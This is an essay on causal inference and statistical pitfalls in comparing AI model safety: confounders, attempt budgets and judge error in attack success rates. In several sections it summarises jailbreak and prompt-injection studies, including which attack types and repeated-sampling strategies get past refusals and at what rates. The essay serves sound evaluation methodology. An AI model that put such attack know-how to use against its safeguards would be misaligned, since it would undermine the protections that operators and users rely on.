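# Confounding and causal inference in comparisons of AI model safety

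## What it means to say that a condition makes a model safer

Testing a language model's safety usually means sending it harmful requests and counting how often it complies. In many tests, researchers compare two conditions, such as two languages, with and without a defense, or with and without written reasoning before the answer, and report that the model is safer in one of them. This is a causal claim because it attributes the difference in the counts to the language, the defense or the reasoning. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies when data support such claims, developed around medicine and the social sciences, and its concepts apply to model testing with few changes.

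Three invented claims will serve as examples:

- The model is safer in English than in Bengali.
- The model is safer with a safety reminder, a paragraph of rules that the operator places in front of every request.
- The model is safer when it reasons before it answers.

The condition is what varies in each claim (language, reminder or reasoning setting). Both conditions are clear in the claim about languages, but the claim about the reminder leaves unclear whether the alternative is no reminder or an older one, and the reminder's effect depends on which it is. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Hernán and Robins (2024) similarly argue in *Causal Inference* that "the effect of aspirin" means nothing until someone states the dose, the duration and the alternative. A safety reminder's wording, length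 and position in the prompt are something like its dose.

### From a harmful prompt to an attack success rate

A test begins with a list of harmful goals, each written as a prompt, such as a request for help with a phishing website. The tester sends each prompt to the model, either unchanged or altered by an attack method. A judge then scores the response 1 if it complies with the harmful request and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which at least one response scores 1 within a stated number of attempts.

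Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks when the rate is a share of goals. The definition should include the number of attempts for the same reason that a medical study states how long it followed its patients. Hernán and Robins imagine a trial of antibiotics in elderly people with plague. One investigator finds that the drug cuts deaths by 95 percent, and another finds that it makes no difference. Both are right, because the first counted deaths over a year and the second over a hundred years.

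The estimand is the quantity that the tester actually wants to know. For Chouldechova and colleagues, it is the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from some population of harmful goals, under stated rules about what the attacker may do, where success is determined by the true standard of harm rather than the judge's approximation of it. The attack success rate is only an estimate of that probability, computed from a finite list of prompts and a fallible judge's verdicts. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) describes the estimand as the "what", the estimator (the method of calculation) as the "how" and the estimate as the "how much".

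### The causal effect, on five prompts

Each prompt has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the safety reminder and Y(0) without it. An outcome equals 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. Jerzy Neyman used potential outcomes for randomized experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to causal questions more widely in the 1970s. The reminder's effect on one prompt is Y(1) − Y(0), and its average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over all prompts in the population of interest.

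Suppose that the full truth about five prompts looks like this:

| The prompt asks for help with | Y(0), no reminder | Y(1), reminder | Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. a phishing website | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. a forged prescription | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3. tracking a former partner | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4. a homemade weapon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. harassing a colleague | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

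The reminder lowers compliance from three prompts in five to two in five, so the average effect is −0.2, a drop of 20 percentage points. In relative terms, it cuts compliance by a third. These two descriptions can leave very different impressions when harm is rare. For example, a rise from one case in a million to three in a million is a tripling, and also a difference of 0.000002.

The average doesn't show that the reminder made things worse on the fifth prompt. Hernán and Robins give an extreme example, a table of twenty Greek gods and their relatives in which a heart transplant kills six who would have lived and saves six who would have died, so its average effect is zero. A finding that a defense "has no effect on safety" is likewise compatible with the defense helping on some prompts and hurting on others.

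Real models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. The ones and zeros therefore become probabilities. If the model complies with the forged-prescription prompt 90 percent of the time without the reminder and 10 percent of the time with it, the effect on that prompt is −0.8. A tester who drew one response under each setting would still see no difference 18 percent of the time.

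Suppose that nobody ran a test and an analyst has only the operator's logs. The operator knew from complaints that the model tends to comply with requests about phishing, prescriptions and stalking, and added the reminder only to prompts on those topics. The logs therefore contain Y(1) for the first three prompts and Y(0) for the other two. The model complied with one of the three prompts that had the reminder and neither of the two that didn't. The reminder therefore appears to raise compliance by 33 percentage points, although it actually lowers compliance by 20.

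The reminder lowered compliance from 100 percent to 33 on the three prompts that carried it, an effect of −67 points. But without the reminder, those prompts would have been 100 points above the other two, so the recorded difference is −67 + 100 = +33 points. Holland gives the same decomposition for the case in which every unit responds equally, where the recorded difference is the effect plus the gap that would have existed anyway. More logs of the same kind would not help, because even a million such prompts would only give the analyst a very precise estimate of +33. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two estimands. A statistical estimand describes a pattern in the data, and a larger sample brings the estimate closer to it. A causal estimand describes what a change would do, and inferring it from the pattern requires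 assumptions or a suitable design.

### What an evaluator can do that a doctor cannot

A doctor can see only one of a patient's two possible outcomes, the one with the transplant or the one without it. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medicine's best answer is the randomized trial, which assigns treatment at random. The two groups then differ only by chance, and the gap in outcomes that would have existed without treatment averages out to zero. The difference between the groups' outcomes therefore estimates the average effect, although no individual's effect is observed.

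An evaluator can fill in both columns, or come close, by running each prompt with and without the reminder. Holland gives two conditions for testing one unit both ways. The outcome must not depend on when the test takes place, and the first test must not affect the result of the second. He gives the example of a light switch. Most people will infer what it does from flicking it, unless the light has been going on and off by itself. A fixed copy of a model that starts every conversation afresh meets these conditions about as well as the switch does. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) calls such systems stateless, meaning that their behavior depends only on the input and their own randomness, not on who is asking. The conditions fail when a service remembers earlier conversations, when a provider changes the model version between two runs, or when a service treats an account more strictly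 after it has sent forty harmful requests.

The evaluator can therefore avoid the mistake in the operator's logs by running every prompt under both conditions. But this only guarantees that the prompts are the same, and the comparison can still go wrong in other ways.

A condition may be bundled, meaning that it changes several things at once. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer on 14.9 percent of them. When the study paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer on 14.1 percent. Even though each question was compared with an altered version of itself, it would have been wrong to attribute the changed answers to gender. Translating a whole prompt into Bengali changes much more than paraphrasing one sentence does.

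The testing may also be unequal, with one attempt per goal under one condition and fifty under the other. Or the judge's errors may differ between conditions (differential judge error), as when it reads English well and Bengali badly. A larger test fixes neither problem. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) consider a judge that favors long responses, with no human verdicts to check it against. They note that judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise.

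Selection is harder to spot because it happens before the test starts. If a tester collects prompts by trying hundreds in English and keeping those that work, the English attack success rate on that list will be close to 100 percent by construction, so Bengali will almost inevitably look safer. The choice of models can also bias a study, for instance when a researcher tests a defense only on models already known to be easy to attack.

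### Confounders, mediators and colliders

In the operator's logs, the model's weakness on certain topics both led the operator to attach the reminder and made compliance more likely. A variable that influences both which condition applies and the outcome is a confounder. Confounding can reverse the sign of an apparent effect. In an example from Hernán and Robins, a drug halves the risk of death, but the people who take it die 50% more often than those who do not, because doctors prescribe it to the sickest patients.

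Confounding is a particular danger when researchers compare different models rather than one model in two settings. König and colleagues discuss calendar time as a confounder. Newer families of models reach a given benchmark score with much less computing power, but their training data also resemble the benchmarks more closely, so the improvement may not be due to better architecture. The claim about reasoning is open to the same objection. If the models that reason are mostly recent ones, and recent models have also had more thorough safety training, then release date affects both reasoning and safety, and researchers may credit reasoning with gains that came from the training.

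A mediator is a variable that the condition changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Suppose that reasoning helps because the model, while thinking, recognizes that a request is harmful and then refuses. Recognition is then the mediator. An analyst who compared only cases in which the model recognized the harm both with and without reasoning would exclude the effect of reasoning on recognition, and might conclude that reasoning does nothing. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* gives another example in its causal diagram, where the choice of model affects a user's outcome only through the text that the model writes. A comparison limited to cases in which two models wrote the same text would therefore find the models equally good.

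A collider is something that two other things both influence. Publication can be a collider because it can depend on both the condition and the outcome. Suppose 100 models have a safety reminder and 100 don't, and the reminder is useless, so half the models in each group have a low attack success rate. Developers publish every result with the reminder because the method is new, but publish results without it only when the rate is low. The public record then contains low rates for 50 of 100 models with the reminder and 50 of 50 models without it, so selective publication makes a useless defense look harmful. A milder form of this selection occurs in practice. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories privately try many variants of a model on a benchmark and then publish the best score.

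An analyst should hold a confounder fixed, let a mediator vary when the question is about the whole effect of the condition, and avoid selecting cases based on a collider. An analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone which variable is which. That takes an experiment or knowledge of how the data came about.

### Observed, inferred and called safer

Even a faultless comparison doesn't settle which conclusions it supports. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of statement, using the example of a medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40 percent on the old one. Those survival rates are a descriptive statement about the patients in the trial, and they are not in dispute. The claim that the treatment would help patients in general is inferential, and its support depends on who took part and how many. The claim that the treatment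 is superior is evaluative, and it also depends on side effects, cost and access, because "superior" may need to mean more than better survival.

For the safety reminder, the descriptive statement is that the judge marked two of five responses as compliant when the reminder was present and three of five when it was absent. The inferential statement is that the reminder lowers compliance across harmful requests of this sort. Five prompts are far too few to support that, and five thousand would support it only for the kinds of request they represent. More prompts would not justify extending the result to other models, because a reminder that works on one model may do nothing for a model with different training.

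A low attack success rate does not establish the evaluative claim that the reminder makes the model safer, because a model that refuses everything would have a rate of zero. The obvious side effect to look for is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which a list of only harmful prompts cannot detect.

The prompts may also fail to represent harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts on which models complied between 31 and 52 percent of the time without any attack, and more than 80 percent of the time in some categories. Several of the prompts were requests for information such as how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one clearly violated the policy it was meant to breach, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A defense that lowered the attack success rate on harmless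 prompts like those two would have a real causal effect on the model's behavior, but it would be odd to say that it made the model safer.

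## When two attack success rates measure different things

A comparison of two attack success rates can mislead even when both are correct. Suppose a model complies with each harmful prompt on 5 percent of attempts, in both English and Bengali. A tester makes one attempt per prompt in English and fifty in Bengali, and counts a prompt as a success if any attempt works. The tester will find a rate of about 5 percent in English and 92 percent in Bengali, entirely because of the difference in the number of attempts.

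### What has to match

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand by a success criterion, a distribution of goals and a set of testing conditions, such as whether the attacker can see the model's internal workings. They call this combination a threat model, a term from computer security. The tester also needs a rule for combining the verdicts on several responses to one goal into a single success or failure.

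Two attack success rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare their estimands and if each rate validly measures its own estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence. A significance test cannot establish either condition, because it deals only with chance variation in the sample.

A valid comparison needs the same estimand for both systems but not the same procedure. For example, a tester measuring a system's toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different instruments for English and French. An identical procedure can also give incomparable results, for instance when developers have trained the newer of two models on the test questions.

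The same model can have very different attack success rates under different testing conditions. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In a constrained coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts.

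The distribution of goals can distort comparisons between kinds of harm. The 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues audited came from Chu and colleagues (2024), who wrote ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded most often in the political category, at over 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited such use. But most of the political prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving details of any campaign. Meta's Llama 3 responded to the two clearly harmless political prompts by asking for more information and refused the only one that clearly broke the policy. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence about political misuse.

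Better prompts would not be enough to rank the categories, because one category's prompts might still be harder to refuse than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the categories would make sense if both sets of prompts came from real users' requests, since the attack success rates would then describe how often the model complies with each kind of request in practice.

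Studies can give the same name to attack success rates that combine verdicts by different rules. Suppose that, out of ten goals, one attack template works only on the first five and another only on the last five. The rate is 100 percent if a goal counts as a success when either template works, but 50 percent if the study reports only the better template. Chouldechova and colleagues found published studies that used the label "Top-1" for each of these rates.

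### 392 responses against one

Their main case is a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023), who tested their own new attack and an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The new attack succeeded on 89 percent of the prompts and the established one on 31 percent, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the new attack was more effective.

The new attack sampled eight responses under each of 49 generation settings, or 392 responses per prompt, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the success rate only modestly compared with letting the judge see every response. The established attack refined its prompt over 500 steps and then gave the judge a single response. In effect, the new attack's rate of 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the established attack's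 0.31 estimates how often a single response is harmful.

The advantage of extra attempts follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that one attempt on a given prompt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, so a prompt that the model refuses 99 times in 100 will almost certainly count as a success for the attacker. The formula also applies to false alarms, so if a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of refusals, independently each time, a model that never complies would also score about 98 percent.

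Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count the established attack as successful if any of 392 prompts from its 500 steps worked. Without such a test, we can't tell from the published figures which attack is stronger.

They also checked whether the new attack succeeded because of the settings or because of the number of attempts. Using the same 100 prompts, they drew 49 responses per prompt under each setting. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. Most of the apparent vulnerability to particular settings therefore came from combining varied responses with many attempts.

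It is unclear how much elaborate attacks add to simply repeating a prompt. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods on eight models, allowing roughly 50 attempts per goal, but their baseline sent each unmodified prompt only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 prompts, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. Their judge rated at least one response harmful for 83 percent of the prompts. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88 percent on that model, and most of the others were below 60 percent.

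The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83 and 88 does not measure what the best attack adds. But the result shows that a single-response baseline is far too weak for an attack with 50 attempts.

### Equal rates at one attempt, unequal risk

Giving both conditions one attempt removes this imbalance, but it can hide a large difference in risk. For example, two models could both have a single-attempt rate of 20 percent if Model A always complies with one prompt in five and never with the rest, while Model B complies with each prompt one time in five.

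| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |

Repeated attempts don't raise the success rate against model A, but against model B, at least one of ten attempts succeeds on 1 − 0.8^10 = 89 percent of prompts. Both models have the same average p, but it is distributed differently across prompts. This also explains the temperature result. As temperature rose, p fell for many prompts but moved slightly above zero for others, so the average barely changed while repeated attempts became much more effective.

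Real models usually fall between A and B. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If every case had p = 0.047 and attempts were independent, the formula would predict 38 percent at ten attempts and 99 percent at 100. The measured rate at 100 attempts is much lower, which suggests that some cases are far more resistant than others, or that repeated attempts on one case tend to fail together.

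*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of prompts that have not produced a harmful response shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A smaller α means that more prompts cluster near p = 0, so the attack success rate grows more slowly. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of attempts leaves 76 percent of the remaining prompts without a harmful response.

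Attack success rates can grow at different speeds as the number of attempts increases, so the ranking of two attacks can reverse. Feng and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. One attack had a lower success rate than another at a single attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for the other.

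Extrapolating from a small test is also risky. Feng and colleagues estimated p for each prompt from 100 attempts and put the estimates into the formula. The resulting predictions for 1,000 attempts missed the true rate by 12 percentage points on average and were nearly always too low. For example, a prompt with p = 0.002 has an 82 percent chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, in which case the estimate of p is zero, but it has an 86 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000. Fitting the distribution of p across all prompts together cut the average error to 1.7 points.

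### What happens under a shared budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated 11 published attacks under a shared limit on calls to the target model. It used five target models, two sets of harmful requests and limits of up to 100 calls per request. On Llama 3.1 8B with a limit of five calls, an attack in which a second language model writes and refines the prompts had a success rate of 60.5 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for an attack that only makes random changes to the text. With 100 calls, the random attack had the higher rate, 96.0 percent compared with 91.5 percent.

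Across the five targets, one attack came first at every budget that He and colleagues ranked, with its success rate rising from 40 percent at one call to 99 percent at 100. The other attacks changed places a good deal. One was eighth at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the requests for two of the models, the broad shape of the curves stayed the same, but the uncertainty ranges of some attacks overlapped. Small gaps at a single budget are therefore poor evidence that one attack is better.

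Even this design did not give every attack the same number of calls. Fixed-template attacks had only five to eight prompts, and repeating a prompt should have produced the same response because He and colleagues set the targets' temperature to zero. The best of these attacks averaged 91 percent with at most eight calls, higher than the scores of most of the automated attacks with 100. At a higher temperature, repeated calls might have raised its score.

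Two attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can also use different amounts of computation, because an attack can do a lot of work between calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, one attack reached a 60 percent success rate with a single call to the target but averaged 17.5 calls to a helper model. Another needed a limit of 13 target calls to reach the same rate but averaged only 7.1 helper calls. The first attack is more efficient when target calls are scarce, and the second when helper calls are.

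*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures the computation an attack uses in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. One pass through a model takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens (pieces of text). An attack that uses the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input, may evaluate more than a hundred candidate prompts in one step. A template attack needs only one response from the target and one verdict from the judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the gradient attack needed about 400 trillion operations per prompt to reach 50 percent success, while the template attack needed 23 trillion. Comparing the two attacks at ten steps each would therefore not compare them at equal computation.

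The choice of computing budget can also change whether a defense appears to help. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra safety training. Under an attack that rewrites its prompts step by step, the original model was more robust at low budgets, and the safety-trained version was more robust at higher ones. Under the gradient attack, the safety-trained version was less robust at every budget.

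Measuring an attack's effort by computation can also distort comparisons. The gradient attack needed twenty times as much computation to reach 50 percent success on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. But each pass through the larger model, which is about fifteen times the size, takes about fifteen times as much computation, so most of that increase could occur even if the larger model were no better at refusing. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) also notes that a ready-made attack copied from the internet would count as using zero operations.

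### Which budget suits which claim

The single-attempt rate suits a claim about people who ask once and accept the response, but it is weak evidence about persistent attackers. For an attacker who uses a company's online service, the natural unit for the attack budget is calls to the model, because providers limit calls and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. Outsiders can also count calls, but they usually cannot calculate the computation inside a closed model, as He and colleagues point out. Someone who has downloaded a model faces no such limit on calls, so computation or money is a better measure, provided the tester also includes ready-made attacks.

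An attack should be called *reliable* only if all k repetitions succeed, not just one of them. If each repetition succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k succeed is p^k. A prompt with p = 0.5 is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding all ten times.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that the success rates of several attacks fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row rather than one. They used only ten prompts. The decline also vanished when they removed the judge's randomness, so their result is better evidence of inconsistent judging than of inconsistent models.

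A tester who claims that one condition is generally safer than another should report attack success rates over a range of attempt budgets, because the condition with the lower rate at one budget may have the higher rate at another. The tester can also use a survival model to analyze the number of attempts until the first success.

A tester who has already made unequal numbers of attempts can sometimes repair the comparison, but only by having kept the verdict on each one. Suppose that a prompt received n attempts, of which c succeeded. The estimated probability of at least one success in a smaller number of attempts, N, is

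1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from n. One success in 50 attempts gives a ten-attempt estimate of 20 percent. The tester can average these estimates over all prompts and compare the result with a condition that received only ten attempts. This works only if the attempts are independent and the tester did not stop at the first success. An attack that learns from its earlier failures breaks the first requirement, so the tester would have to rerun it with the smaller budget.

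## Judges that err more in one condition than in another

A comparison with equal numbers of attempts can still be unfair if the judge's error rates differ between the two conditions. A judge can err by missing a harmful response or by marking a harmless one as harmful. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses it marks as harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it marks as harmful.

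Suppose that a tester draws one response per prompt, and that a share *a* of the responses is truly harmful. Correct flags then make up TPR × a of all responses, and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − a). On average, the tester will measure an attack success rate of

measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. In their example, both systems comply with half the prompts, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of each system's responses.

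| Per 100 responses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses missed | 12 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 15 |
| Marked as harmful | 46 | 60 |

For System A, the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR is 0.16, so the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For System B, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30, so the measured rate is 0.60. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but most of its mistakes on A are misses and most on B are false alarms. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would not reveal that the 14-point gap is spurious.

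Judge error rates that differ between conditions can create a gap, hide one or reverse its direction. Error rates that are the same in both conditions distort the comparison less, because the measured difference is then (TPR − FPR) times the true difference. With System A's error rates in both conditions, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 12, and a true gap of zero would still be measured as zero.

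False alarms matter most when harmful responses are rare. If two conditions both have a true rate of 2 percent and the judge catches 95 percent of harmful responses in each, a false positive rate of 1 percent gives a measured rate of 2.9 percent, and a false positive rate of 5 percent gives 6.8 percent. Repeated attempts increase the difference because independent false alarms accumulate. With 50 attempts per goal, false positive rates of 1 and 2 percent would by themselves produce at least one false alarm for 39 and 64 percent of goals.

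Chouldechova and colleagues collected cases in which judges probably erred more in one condition than in another. Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely. Two judges, one rule-based and one built on GPT-4, often marked such responses as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may provoke incoherent responses, and common judges tend to count some of these as successful attacks.

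### Correcting the measured rate

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for *a* gives the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System B, which removes the gap between them.

In practice the tester has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

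[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of judged responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the calibration set. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The other two come from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly, and judging more responses does not reduce them.

These terms can be large. Suppose the tester judges 500 responses from each system, and people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones from each. The uncorrected gap is 14 points with a 95 percent margin of about 6 points, so it looks well established. The corrected gap is zero with a margin of about 16 points. Even with unlimited judged responses, the margin would be about 13 points.

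The stability of the correction depends on its denominator, TPR − FPR, which is called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, and the margin of error grows roughly in proportion to 1/J. In simulations from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the best alternatives when the judge had a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4.

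Those alternatives start from the human labels and use the judge only to reduce their noise. One of them, PPI++ (a form of prediction-powered inference), takes the average human label in the calibration set and adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger or smaller share of responses in the full test than in the calibration set. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is roughly what the human labels alone would give. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10 percent of the votes for calibration. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++.

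A mediocre judge may not be worth correcting. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly on the test. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, it must be at least 85 percent accurate to meet their condition, even with unlimited judged responses. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and none met the condition, though one judge did on an easier benchmark.

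### Why one calibration set is not enough

When a judge's error rates differ between conditions, they need to be measured separately in each one, even though the extra human labels are expensive. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the true rate differs between the calibration set and the test set, but the correction requires the judge's TPR and FPR to stay the same, and differential judge error violates that assumption.

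Pooling the calibration data from Systems A and B would give a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates would then be 38 percent for A and 62 percent for B, so the correction would widen the spurious gap from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case from real data, though the test measured accuracy rather than safety. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

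| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Shared calibration gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

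Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. A large difference is a reason not to share calibration, but sharing can be unsafe even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. J can also be the same for two systems when the judge makes quite different errors on them, as with systems A and B, where it is 0.60 for both. A tester should therefore compare the TPRs and the FPRs separately.

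### The same attack, first and last

Which attack looks strongest can depend on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) with the same 50 harmful requests. They scored the responses with three judges. A keyword rule counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each response a risk score. Qwen3-30B used a written rubric that gave refusals zero and scored other responses by how specific and convincing they were.

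The table gives success rates over all 150 combinations of request and model, in percent.

| | Keyword rule | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Fictional framing | 66.0 | 0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranked first under both the keyword rule and the classifier but last under the rubric judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that went to the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

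The keyword rule's errors therefore seem to depend heavily on the condition. If the rubric judge were always right, the keyword rule's FPR would be at least 96 percent for translated requests and at most 14 percent for unmodified ones. J would then be close to zero for translated requests, so the keyword rule's score there could not be corrected. But nobody has validated the rubric judge on these responses, so 2.7 percent may not be the true rate either. The model used as the rubric judge also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which may have helped that attack score 100 percent on Vicuna.

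The number of attempts also affected the results. On Vicuna, under the rubric judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64 percent of the time with up to 25 responses per request, while fictional framing succeeded 32 percent of the time with one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, the success rate of fictional framing rose to 66 percent and that of rewriting fell to 16 percent. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the lower response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

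In a third experiment, Llama 2 received each unmodified request 100 times. With a single response per request, the success rate had been zero under all three judges. With 100, it was 100 percent under the keyword rule, 80 percent under the classifier, 50 percent under the rubric judge and about 42 percent on an informal reading. Some of the keyword rule's successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Repetition probably exposed real failures, but the number differed by a factor of two between judges.

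Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. They ran the complete experiment once and had no independent labels for measuring the judges' errors. A swing from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead would be hard to attribute to the choice of 50 requests alone, but a single run cannot show how much the results would vary between runs.

### Judges across languages

Comparisons between languages are especially prone to this problem, because the judge may read one language better than the other. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four language models as judges on 419 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer, in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. The judges changed their verdict on 10.7 to 14.4 percent of comparisons when the language changed. All four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, was 78.8 percent accurate in English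 and 72.8 percent accurate in Chinese.

Some of those changes might have occurred after any rewording, since the test had no English paraphrases for comparison. But random instability would not explain why accuracy fell for every judge. When Yin showed the judges an answer beside its Chinese translation, they usually called a tie, and when they did choose, they more often chose the Chinese version, so they did not simply favor English. The test measured how well the answers followed instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about safety verdicts.

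In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated GPT-4o-mini's responses from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and asked six judges whether each version was safe. Most judges were fairly consistent across languages on requests about violence, crime and similar harms, but much less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

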